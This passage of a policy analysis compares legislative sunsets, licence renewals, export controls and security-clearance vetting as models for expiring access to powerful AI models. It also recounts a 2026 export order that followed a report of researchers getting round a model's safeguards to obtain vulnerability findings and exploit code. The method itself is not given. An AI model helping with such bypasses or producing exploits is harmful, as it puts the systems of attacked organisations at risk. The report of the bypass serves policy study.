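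| Deadline set by Congress | What Congress did | Main changes to the law |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years | None |
| End of 2017 | Renewed it in January 2018 for about six years | New rules for searches and limits on the FBI |
| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Extensive changes |
| April 2026 | Extended it to 12 June | No major change |
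| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse | The power ended, apart from existing court orders |

Congress has generally amended Section 702 only when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal required annual training for FBI staff who search Section 702 data and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. CyberScoop reported that officials had run hundreds of thousands of improper searches before the renewal, and that its backers count 56 changes made in response to criticism. In this case, the deadline led Congress to act on how the agencies had used their access.

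The same law also expanded the power, adding drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies could collect intelligence and widening the range of companies that had to help them.

Time pressure also helped to defeat some of the proposed limits. The Senate rejected a narrow warrant requirement by 50 votes to 42, and *FISA Section 702*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, attributes the defeat to fear of the approaching deadline and pressure from the White House. The Senate passed the renewal shortly after the old law expired at midnight. The new term was two years, which gave critics another chance soon afterwards. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*, it was the shortest term Congress had ever included in a renewal.

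In April 2026, lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement resisted a long renewal and won a ten-day extension, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026). Congress later moved the date to 12 June. By then the dispute was also about who would control the power. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). A new person in charge is a fair reason to review a dangerous power, much as a new owner is a reason to review an AI customer. However, the power lapsed after a political deadlock rather than a review that found fresh misuse.

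The surveillance continued even after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court had approved new procedures on 17 March 2026 and that existing orders remain valid until they expire. Agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027. In 2008, Yahoo tested a similar rule by refusing to obey an order issued under an earlier law that had since lapsed. The court ordered it to comply, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. In late November 2026 the law was still expired, and senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew it before the new Congress took office.

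AI providers could run into the same problem if an access tier and the grants made under it have separate time limits. Suppose a provider closes a tier on 1 June but lets existing one-year grants run to their end. A customer approved on 31 May would keep its access for almost a year after the closure. The closure would do little to reduce risk in June unless the provider also shortened existing grants.

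### The 2015 cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and with the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. The law lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown. It has now lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

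Since then Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on a long renewal. A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended the law by less than three months, to 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). In late November the law was still due to expire on 11 December.

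These deadlines gave Paul leverage but don't seem to have improved the law. Much of the burden has fallen on the companies that rely on it. Industry groups and federal officials warned that a lapse could discourage companies from reporting breaches. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, that even short renewals were counterproductive. AI customers could face similar uncertainty. A hospital whose access was renewed three weeks at a time would struggle to justify training its staff on the model.

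### When applying keeps a licence alive

A law with a sunset clause lapses if legislators fail to agree on renewing it, but a licence can outlast its end date because an agency is slow. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 558(c)), if the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity submits a complete renewal application on time, the old licence stays valid until the agency makes a final decision. This protects businesses from delays they did not cause, but neither the holder nor the agency faces any consequence if the decision takes years.

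A renewable permit can stay in force long after its term ends if the regulator is slow to review it. Under the US Clean Water Act, a permit to discharge waste into a river lasts at most five years, so that regulators can tighten the limits as treatment improves. The holder normally applies for renewal 180 days before the permit expires. If the regulator has not decided by the expiry date, the old permit continues with its old limits. Merrimack Station, a coal-fired power plant in New Hampshire, received a permit in 1992 that was due to expire in 1997. It remained in force until the Environmental Protection Agency issued the next one in 2020.

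Section 558(c) does not bind private companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic could choose another rule for the access they grant. The section would probably apply to a federal licence to use or release an AI model, because the act counts permits, approvals and registrations as licences. If Congress wanted such a licence to end on its expiry date, it would have to write an exception or give the agency enough staff to decide renewal applications before then.

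### Broadcasters

US radio and television stations hold licences for up to eight years, but renewal is close to automatic for a station that has behaved reasonably well. Until 1996, a rival could apply for the same licence when it came up for renewal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) compared the two applicants but gave the existing owner credit for good past service, a preference known as a *renewal expectancy*. A federal appeals court upheld this preference in 1982, accepting the FCC's arguments that owners invest more when they expect to keep a licence and that a challenger may not deliver what it promises.

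Congress went further in 1996, requiring the FCC to renew a station's licence if it has served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and committed no smaller violations that together show a pattern of abuse. The FCC cannot consider whether another applicant would do better. An AI provider can usually serve one customer without cutting off another, so it has even less reason to compare them. The argument about investment applies more directly to AI access, since a security team will build its work around a model only if it expects to keep that access.

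The most famous refusal to renew a licence happened because outsiders won the right to take part in the review. In 1964 civil rights campaigners and the United Church of Christ opposed the renewal of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, over its treatment of Black viewers and of racial issues. The FCC renewed the licence for one year without a hearing. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that viewers had the right to take part and ordered the FCC to hold a hearing. The FCC then renewed the licence again, and in 1969 the court overturned that decision too.

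### The Federal Select Agent Program

The closest parallel to renewable access to a dangerous AI model is the registration of laboratories that work with anthrax, Ebola virus and other dangerous pathogens and toxins. In the United States, these laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture. A registration lasts up to three years and covers particular agents, work and places. The laboratory must apply to amend it before changing any of these, and a change of ownership also requires an amendment.

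Each person who will have access needs approval, as the laboratory does, and the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and other records. This approval also lasts for up to three years. A 2012 rule change reduced the maximum from five. Anthropic, by contrast, leaves the choice of new users largely to the customer's administrator.

Government inspectors visit laboratories before approving or renewing a registration and can arrive unannounced. Each laboratory must inspect itself every year and keep records of who handled what. The system is manageable because only a few hundred organisations are registered. Inspectors can also count vials and test door locks, while an AI company has no comparable physical evidence to examine.

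In 2019 CDC inspectors found failures at the army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, including in how it decontaminated waste water. The CDC could act before the laboratory's registration expired, and it halted work with select agents there for several months.

Other problems were discovered only by outsiders. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, from a select agent, and the university did not report it. A watchdog group uncovered the case the following year through a public records request. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. For more than a decade, the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah shipped anthrax spores that it believed it had killed with radiation. In 2015 a private company in Maryland discovered that some were still alive. The programme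 does not regulate killed spores, so it largely did not check those shipments. A reviewer of AI usage could similarly miss misuse that a customer had labelled as a routine security test.

### When expiry changed the outcome

Renewal was easiest to refuse when few people depended on what was expiring. Ohio's small boards closed far more often than major agencies elsewhere. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, suspected that states had abolished only trivial regulations they would have repealed anyway. Expiry might similarly remove an AI provider's dormant accounts but leave its largest customers in place, although they could do more harm.

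Important powers changed when opponents could block renewal and supporters wanted it enough to bargain, as with Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. This has not yet happened with the cyber law, where the main demand is for an added provision on speech and Congress has preferred to extend the expiry date. An AI customer's renewal may have no opponent, because the provider earns money from the customer and the people whom misuse would harm probably don't know that the customer has access. For its most dangerous tiers, a provider could ask someone outside the sales team to argue against each renewal.

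Reviewers also needed time, staff and a way to check what they were told. The Texas commission has permanent staff, and select agent inspectors can enter laboratories. The FCC, by contrast, kept renewing WLBT's licence until a court intervened. An AI provider that asked a few busy employees to approve hundreds of renewals a month would probably keep renewing access as the FCC did, even if every grant had an expiry date.

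Decision-makers were also more willing to let something expire when the consequences were bearable. Congress let Section 702 lapse with nine months of collection still authorised, and Texas gives an abolished agency up to a year to wind up its affairs. But the grace period has to end. Under 558(c) it can last for decades, so the regulator has little reason to hurry. An AI provider that moves customers to a lower tier during a late review could limit their time there to 30 days, then end the grant even if the review was unfinished. It would need enough staff to finish reviews on time.

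## Export licences

A US company that wants to send certain technology abroad needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Like an access grant, an export licence names the recipient, limits what they may do, and has an end date, though BIS can cancel it at any time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to cut off access to two AI models three days after their release.

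### What a licence covers

A licence application identifies the item, the buyer, any other parties and the *end use*, which is what the buyer intends to do with the item. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the licensing part of the export regulations, the licence covers only what the application describes. BIS can add conditions, such as regular reports from the recipient, and the exporter must tell everyone bound by them. BIS also caps the quantity and value of physical goods, but not of software or technology. An AI provider, however, could easily cap the number of requests a customer makes.

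A BIS export licence normally lasts four years. An older text of the rule, reproduced by Chan Robles, set the normal term at 24 months. Arms export licences also last four years, under eCFR's *§ 123.21 Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*, but end sooner if the exporter ships the full amount. A BIS licence for goods in short supply lasts only one year, and an emergency licence ends by the last day of the month after it is issued.

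The holder can ask for an extension while the licence is still valid, for example because a project will take longer than four years. BIS will not change the parties or the destination as part of an extension. An exporter that doesn't get an extension has to apply again. BIS then considers how reliable each party is and any intelligence it has on them, which could include how the buyer behaved under the last licence. But Part 750 doesn't require anyone to examine how the buyer used earlier shipments, so an exporter can get a new licence without such a review.

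The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any licence application, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the President. But the deadlines favour the exporter. A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, and the government is supposed to settle each application within 90 days, although time spent on some delays, including certain checks abroad, doesn't count.

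Two other rules would suit AI access well. The exporter should submit a new application if a company named on the licence changes owner, but doesn't need to if the company moves to another address in the same country. If the exporter lied or hid an important fact to get the licence, it is void from the day BIS issued it. Exporters must also keep records, generally for five years, so an investigator can look back much further than the 30 days for which Anthropic normally promises to keep usage data.

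BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order a ship to return its cargo. But if the licence ends after the goods arrive, the buyer keeps them and only further shipments stop.

### Deemed exports

Under US law, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a chip design company in California shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer in its office, this counts as a *deemed export* to India, and the company needs a licence if it would have needed one to send the files there. The rule generally exempts permanent residents and people with asylum.

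If BIS allows a German company to receive a technology, the licence also covers permanent employees of other nationalities at the approved site, unless a condition excludes particular countries. BIS therefore approves a site and most of its staff, much as Anthropic approves an organisation and lets its administrator add users.

Access by nationality is harder to control when the technology is a hosted AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers, points out that employees can reach a model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent that sends it their requests. Some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically. Whether access to a model counts as an export is disputed, but if it does, an employer could make a deemed export without anyone having chosen the model.

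### Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big makers of memory chips, run plants in China that depend on American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of that equipment in 2022, it exempted both companies. They later held *validated end-user* status, which had no fixed end date and let approved plants receive listed equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) updated the list.

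The Commerce Department withdrew the companies' validated end-user authorizations in September 2025 through BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). Samsung and SK Hynix had 120 days before the change took effect, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. Commerce called the exemptions a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It was willing to license equipment to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

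In December 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix received approval to ship equipment to their Chinese plants during 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) reports that they have to apply every year from 2027. Each application lets the US Commerce Department ask whether new equipment is for maintenance or expansion. Under the old status, it could not ask this about each shipment.

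It isn't always obvious whether a change adds capacity. SK Hynix built a cleanroom at its plant in Dalian in 2023 and left part of it empty. It argues that filling the space with tools would not add capacity, because the room already exists. The US Commerce Department did not accept this at a meeting in late October 2026, but it didn't formally refuse the licence either, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026).

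Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the news agency's reporting, says the companies' managers have complained openly that political tension is harming their business in China. It also says yearly licensing limits how far the companies can refit their plants. Samsung told Reuters that it was upgrading its plant in close cooperation with Washington. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that the United States is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it wants.

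In early November, SK Hynix was still negotiating a licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027. No decision appears to have become public by early December, when the 2026 approval had less than four weeks left. The Korea Times (2026), in *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory*, reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters on 4 December that the department had also not granted the licences for expansion.

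By then the application had become part of a negotiation over American investment. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York, but only if the US government let SK Hynix expand its factory capacity in Dalian, China, to help pay for them. Its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August and rewrote the applications several times with the department's help. Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December, partly because the market for flash memory had weakened. An AI provider could similarly turn a safety review into a bargain if its sales team discussed the review and the customer's next contract at the same meeting.

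Samsung and SK Hynix have also prepared for a refusal. They increased spending on equipment for their Chinese plants through 2027 even as future access became less predictable, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool* (Wang, 2026). They have tested Chinese tools that cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). If those tools prove good enough, the threat of losing a licence will matter less. An AI customer on a one-year grant would have the same reason to keep a second model ready.

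### Checking the buyer

Before it decides on a licence, BIS can send someone to carry out a *pre-licence check*, which establishes who the recipient is, whether it is reliable, and whether the application describes it truthfully. Officials can also visit after delivery to check that the item is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as promised. These visits depend on the cooperation of foreign governments. If the buyer or its government prevents a pre-licence check, BIS takes that into account in its decision. An AI provider could treat a customer's refusal to answer questions in the same way.

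Large sales of AI chips to China depend on these checks. The United States began allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in December 2025. Chinese buyers had to verify their customers' identities and prevent unauthorised access, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. By May 2026, BIS had approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips in the companies' applications, according to congressional documents described in *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean site iNews24.

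About 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which accounted for 122,000 of the chips, only in June, after the approvals. A later review would have picked up that change in time if the chips had not already shipped. Tencent, which accounted for the other 150,000, had been on the list since January 2025, so the department had that information when it approved the sale. Being on the list does not automatically block an export licence.

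Nvidia's applications also named firms suspected of smuggling chips as possible installers of data centre equipment. Nvidia judged the risk of diversion to be low. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether Commerce had reviewed the applications properly. Commerce replied that it had examined each one against its security requirements. Nvidia has since stopped supplying the H200 to China, and it is unclear how many of the approved chips arrived.

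A visit to a data centre could answer part of that question, because an inspector can count the chips, read their serial numbers and check whether the company on the licence occupies the building. An AI provider can't establish any of this from its server logs. They might show sensible questions about hospital networks from an account in a hospital's name, even though the person typing them is in another country and has never worked for the hospital.

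An inspector sees only one day, and a chip looks the same whether it was used the previous month to train a shopping assistant or a missile guidance system. A usage log shows what the customer asked for and what the model produced over the whole period for which the provider keeps it. The provider can search the logs of all its customers without a visa or a foreign government's permission. Neither an inspection nor a log shows what the customer later did with the output. For its highest tier, a provider could reasonably read the logs and also visit the customer's office, or at least arrange a call with several members of the team.

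### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for its Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, whether inside the United States or abroad. The requirement included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

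The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

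The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that foreign powers could use the models for cyberattacks. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows BIS to require a licence when exports might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

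Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second concern some factual basis. There is also a good argument for acting quickly, because a working method for getting round safeguards can spread online within hours, and months of notice would give attackers time to use it.

Anthropic argued that the report showed very little danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government never published a detailed case against it. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies, since no company can make a model completely resistant to such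 methods.

Other critics questioned the legal basis. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer does not receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS might not already have had it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, but chips and models raise different legal questions.

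Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order after losing access to Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, a British defence think tank, objected that a small group was deciding access to AI for security reasons that outsiders could not see, and that users in allied countries could lose a model overnight. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European politicians called the power to cut off access a "kill switch".

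The government restored access in two steps, starting on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos models before the order, but the first approval covered only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

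On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said the department did so because Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

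Anthropic also published its own promises, including earlier government access to new models and computing power for government research. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so customers still faced some disruption after the models returned.

### Sudden revocation and scheduled renewal

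A scheduled review could not have dealt with the June report. The models had been available for only three days, and no sensible provider would review customers that often. If the danger had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for a renewal date would have been reckless. A provider that adopts fixed terms will still need the power to revoke access immediately.

But the order was a poor fit for the problem. Amazon's technique did not depend on the user's nationality, so an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign spy. The technique also gave little to Mythos customers, who already had permission to use a version with fewer safeguards. The government may have had a wider worry about foreign access, but then it is unclear why it acted three days after release instead of before.

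The less restricted model came back first because the government could approve its users by name. This is a practical argument for access grants. A provider that keeps an up-to-date list of its customers and their staff can suspend some of them without cutting off the rest. Anthropic had vetted its Glasswing partners but could not quickly sort their users by nationality, and it later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect such information. Regular renewal reviews could keep these details current. They would also let a provider agree in advance which customers, such as a power grid operator under attack, must keep access during an emergency.

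The amount of notice affected how much damage each change did.

| Permission that ended | Notice | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung and SK Hynix's validated end-user status, 2025 | 120 days | Shipments could continue until the end of the year | One-year approvals for 2026 |
| Licence exemptions for some advanced chips sold to China, November 2026 | 3 days | Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments | Exporters must apply for licences |
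| Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, June 2026 | 90 minutes | Anthropic shut both models down for everyone | Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days |

The November change closed a route by which Chinese companies could get advanced chips after an outside packaging or testing firm confirmed that the chips needed no licence. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) quoted an industry source who expected the government to approve many phone chips anyway, but warned that waiting for approval could seriously disrupt production.

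Advance notice helps only if the danger isn't urgent. Months of warning make sense when a customer will need a new security certificate, but not when the provider has caught it selling access to criminals. For cases in between, a provider could suspend access immediately and set an end date for the suspension. BIS sets end dates for emergency permissions, which expire within about two months, but it ended the June restriction only when officials decided that Anthropic had met their concerns. A suspension that lapsed after two weeks unless a reviewer gave written reasons would push the provider to investigate. The provider would need enough staff to finish on time, or a dangerous customer might regain access because the investigation was incomplete.

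The withdrawal on 30 June left Anthropic with conditional permission that has no published end date and that the government can revoke again. HSF Kramer warned that companies outside the United States may hesitate to rely on American models under such an arrangement. With a fixed term, they would at least know when to have a replacement ready. But SK Hynix has a fixed term, and in December it still seemed unsure whether it could maintain its plant in January. For renewal to give customers more certainty, a provider would have to decide well before the old grant ran out.

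## Security clearances and the move from periodic to continuous checks

For decades the US government re-examined people with security clearances on a fixed cycle. At the end of June 2026 it ended this practice, with a few exceptions, and now relies mainly on continuous automated record searches. An AI provider that already monitors its customers faces a similar choice about whether to use fixed renewal dates.

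### Reviews without expiry

A security clearance is a decision that the government can trust someone with classified information. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depend on how much damage a leak would do. A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but they must also need it for their work, a requirement known as *need to know*.

In a *periodic reinvestigation*, the government rechecked each clearance holder after a set number of years. In 2021, the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) put the interval at five years for Top Secret, ten for Secret and fifteen for Confidential. The holder filled in a long questionnaire about jobs, addresses, foreign contacts, arrests, debts and drug use, and investigators searched criminal and credit records. For Top Secret, they also interviewed the holder and people who knew them, and some intelligence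 agencies added a polygraph test.

These reviews had due dates, but the clearances did not expire. If the government was late, the holder normally kept both the clearance and the access, as the Pentagon reminded its offices in 2016. Reviews were often late. *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a backlog of about 725,000 cases in April 2018, including first-time investigations. At that time, a contractor's first Top Secret clearance took around a year and a half. The Pentagon had already lengthened the interval between Top Secret reviews from five years to six to reduce the load.

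An American clearance holder whose review was two years late had the same access as one who had just passed. The American experience is therefore much better evidence about periodic review than about expiry.

### Ames, Alexis and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Moscow paid him more than $2 million, and at least ten people who had secretly helped the United States were executed because of what he sold. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, in which an examiner uses recorded signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating to judge whether someone is lying.

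In 1989 a colleague reported that Ames seemed to have far more money than his salary could explain. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The CIA looked into his finances, but slowly, because the investigator also had other work. When it reinvestigated him in 1991, the polygraph examiners did not have the full story about his money. He passed, and the FBI arrested him almost three years later. The review took place while he was spying, so its timing mattered less than the CIA's failure to follow up its most important clue properly and give the examiners the information it already held.

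Aaron Alexis received a Secret clearance in 2008 as a Navy reservist. He had left a 2004 arrest off his questionnaire. Investigators learned of it anyway, but they reported that he had deflated a man's tyres without mentioning that he had shot them. Police arrested him again in 2008 and in 2010, the second time for firing a gun in his flat. He kept his clearance despite both arrests and used it to get a job with a Navy contractor after leaving the service.

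In August 2013 Alexis told police in Newport, Rhode Island, that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. The police sent a report to the local naval station. His employer withdrew his access, then restored it within days without telling the Navy. Less than six weeks after he spoke to the police, he killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard; his next reinvestigation was not due until about 2017.

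Timing mattered in this case, because a five-year cycle would have brought a review in about 2012, after both later arrests. But that review would have come before the Newport episode, the clearest warning, and no realistic cycle would have placed one in the six weeks after it. Data was also missing at the start, and at the end neither the employer nor the naval station raised an alarm, though both knew enough to do so.

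Jack Teixeira worked on computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and began sharing classified material online the following year. Colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022, and his superiors told him to stop. They warned him again in October, and in January 2023 someone saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. He kept his access until shortly before his arrest in April.

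The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that the leaks would probably have ended months sooner if they had reported him. His next review would not have been due until about 2026, but the people who could have stopped him already knew what he was doing, so this was almost entirely a failure to act.

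A real expiry date might have helped a little with Teixeira. If his access had lapsed every three months unless a superior signed a statement that he had committed no security violations, then by the end of 2022 somebody would have had to report the September and October incidents, lie about them, or let his access end. Some of his superiors might have lied, but signing a false statement is harder to do and to excuse afterwards than keeping him on without signing anything, which the existing system allowed.

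### Automated record checks

The government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 in 2018. It replaces periodic reinvestigation with *continuous vetting*, meaning automated searches of records about a person. Investigators look further when a search turns up a possible problem. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the main vetting service.

DCSA (2022) described a four-step process. Its system takes data from criminal, terrorism and financial databases and from public records, and produces an alert when something relevant appears. Staff then assess whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. If it is, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the person's eligibility. DCSA also planned to monitor foreign travel.

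By October 2021 DCSA had enrolled about 3.6 million people, covering every service member, civilian employee and contractor with a Defense Department clearance. The number was close to 4 million in September 2024, according to Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce*, and appears to have changed little since. In September 2026 a DCSA official said that about 948,000 contractor employees made up roughly a quarter of the total (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

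Continuous checks find problems sooner. Under a ten-year cycle, a problem that arises at a random point goes unreviewed for five years on average. William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, gave two examples in 2021. In one, the agency learned of an arrest warrant for attempted murder the day after the incident, five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). In the other, DCSA received an alert about possible terrorism three days after enrolling the person, whose next review might have been eight years away, according to Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021).

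DCSA chose these examples, so they probably make the system look better than it is. In the first case, police had already issued the warrant. In the second, another government agency was already investigating the person, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. Continuous vetting is good at quickly alerting employers to what another authority already knows, but it can do much less about a problem that nobody has entered in a database.

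The same limit applies to the three earlier cases. The third column below is a judgement about what today's checks would probably have found.

| Person | Scheduled review | Automated record checks | People who already knew something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Took place in 1991, and he passed | Might have flagged his large cash transactions | A colleague, from 1989 |
| Alexis | Due about 2017 | Should have flagged two arrests, but probably not the Newport episode, which led to no arrest | His employer and the naval station |
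| Teixeira | Due about 2026 | Nothing obvious to find | His superiors |

Teixeira is the hardest case for the new system, because DCSA had enrolled all the department's clearance holders in it before he began leaking. His unit kept notes about him, but they were not in a criminal or financial database.

An AI provider could copy part of this approach by subscribing to company registers, sanctions lists and news of security breaches, and reviewing a customer again when new information about them appeared. But police and credit agencies don't keep records of who has misused an AI model, so the provider depends mostly on its own monitoring of usage to detect misuse.

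### Alerts that wait for an answer

With continuous checks, staff still have to review the alerts and pick out the high-risk ones. Jamison reported that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026 and took 13 days on average to review them. The department rated 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent, or roughly 10,000, as high.

Some alerts lead to a full investigation. The number of these follow-up cases pending at DCSA grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of the reform. The increase helped push DCSA's total pending investigations from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. Continuous checks can produce a backlog of unanswered alerts,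 which is arguably worse than the backlog of overdue reviews in a periodic system, since each alert is a sign that something may be wrong.

Delays also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. LaToya Coleman, head of enterprise security at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. She asked for expected processing times and for company security officers to help resolve alerts. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information and had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. Lindy Kyzer of the recruitment site ClearanceJobs complained the same month that the government lacked data on how quickly it resolves alerts.

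GAO's surveys suggest an uneven improvement. In 2024, 23 of the 45 agencies it questioned said the reform had improved their ability to manage risk when taking on staff, and 12 saw no change. Many singled out continuous vetting for giving them prompt information. Contractors were less positive, with an estimated 22 percent reporting an improvement and 45 percent no change. About 35 percent of contractors had at least some difficulty finding out about investigations that followed an alert. The surveys measured opinions about risk, not how many spies or violent employees the checks have caught.

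GAO has been more critical of the computer system behind the reform. The Pentagon began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026). Executive Gov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* reported that the programme still had no reliable schedule in February 2026. Two months earlier, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) had warned that clearance data had significant reliability problems, which were affecting oversight. Poor data make it hard to know whether continuous vetting works better than the periodic checks it replaced.

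GAO told Congress in February that initial Top Secret clearances had taken steadily longer from 2022 to 2025. Investigations have since become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the fastest 90 percent of investigations for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, took an average of 67 days, down from 157 three quarters earlier. The average for all high-risk investigations was 82 days. But in the same report, officials rated their own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late. They don't expect people in national security jobs to be under the full version until the 2028 fiscal year.

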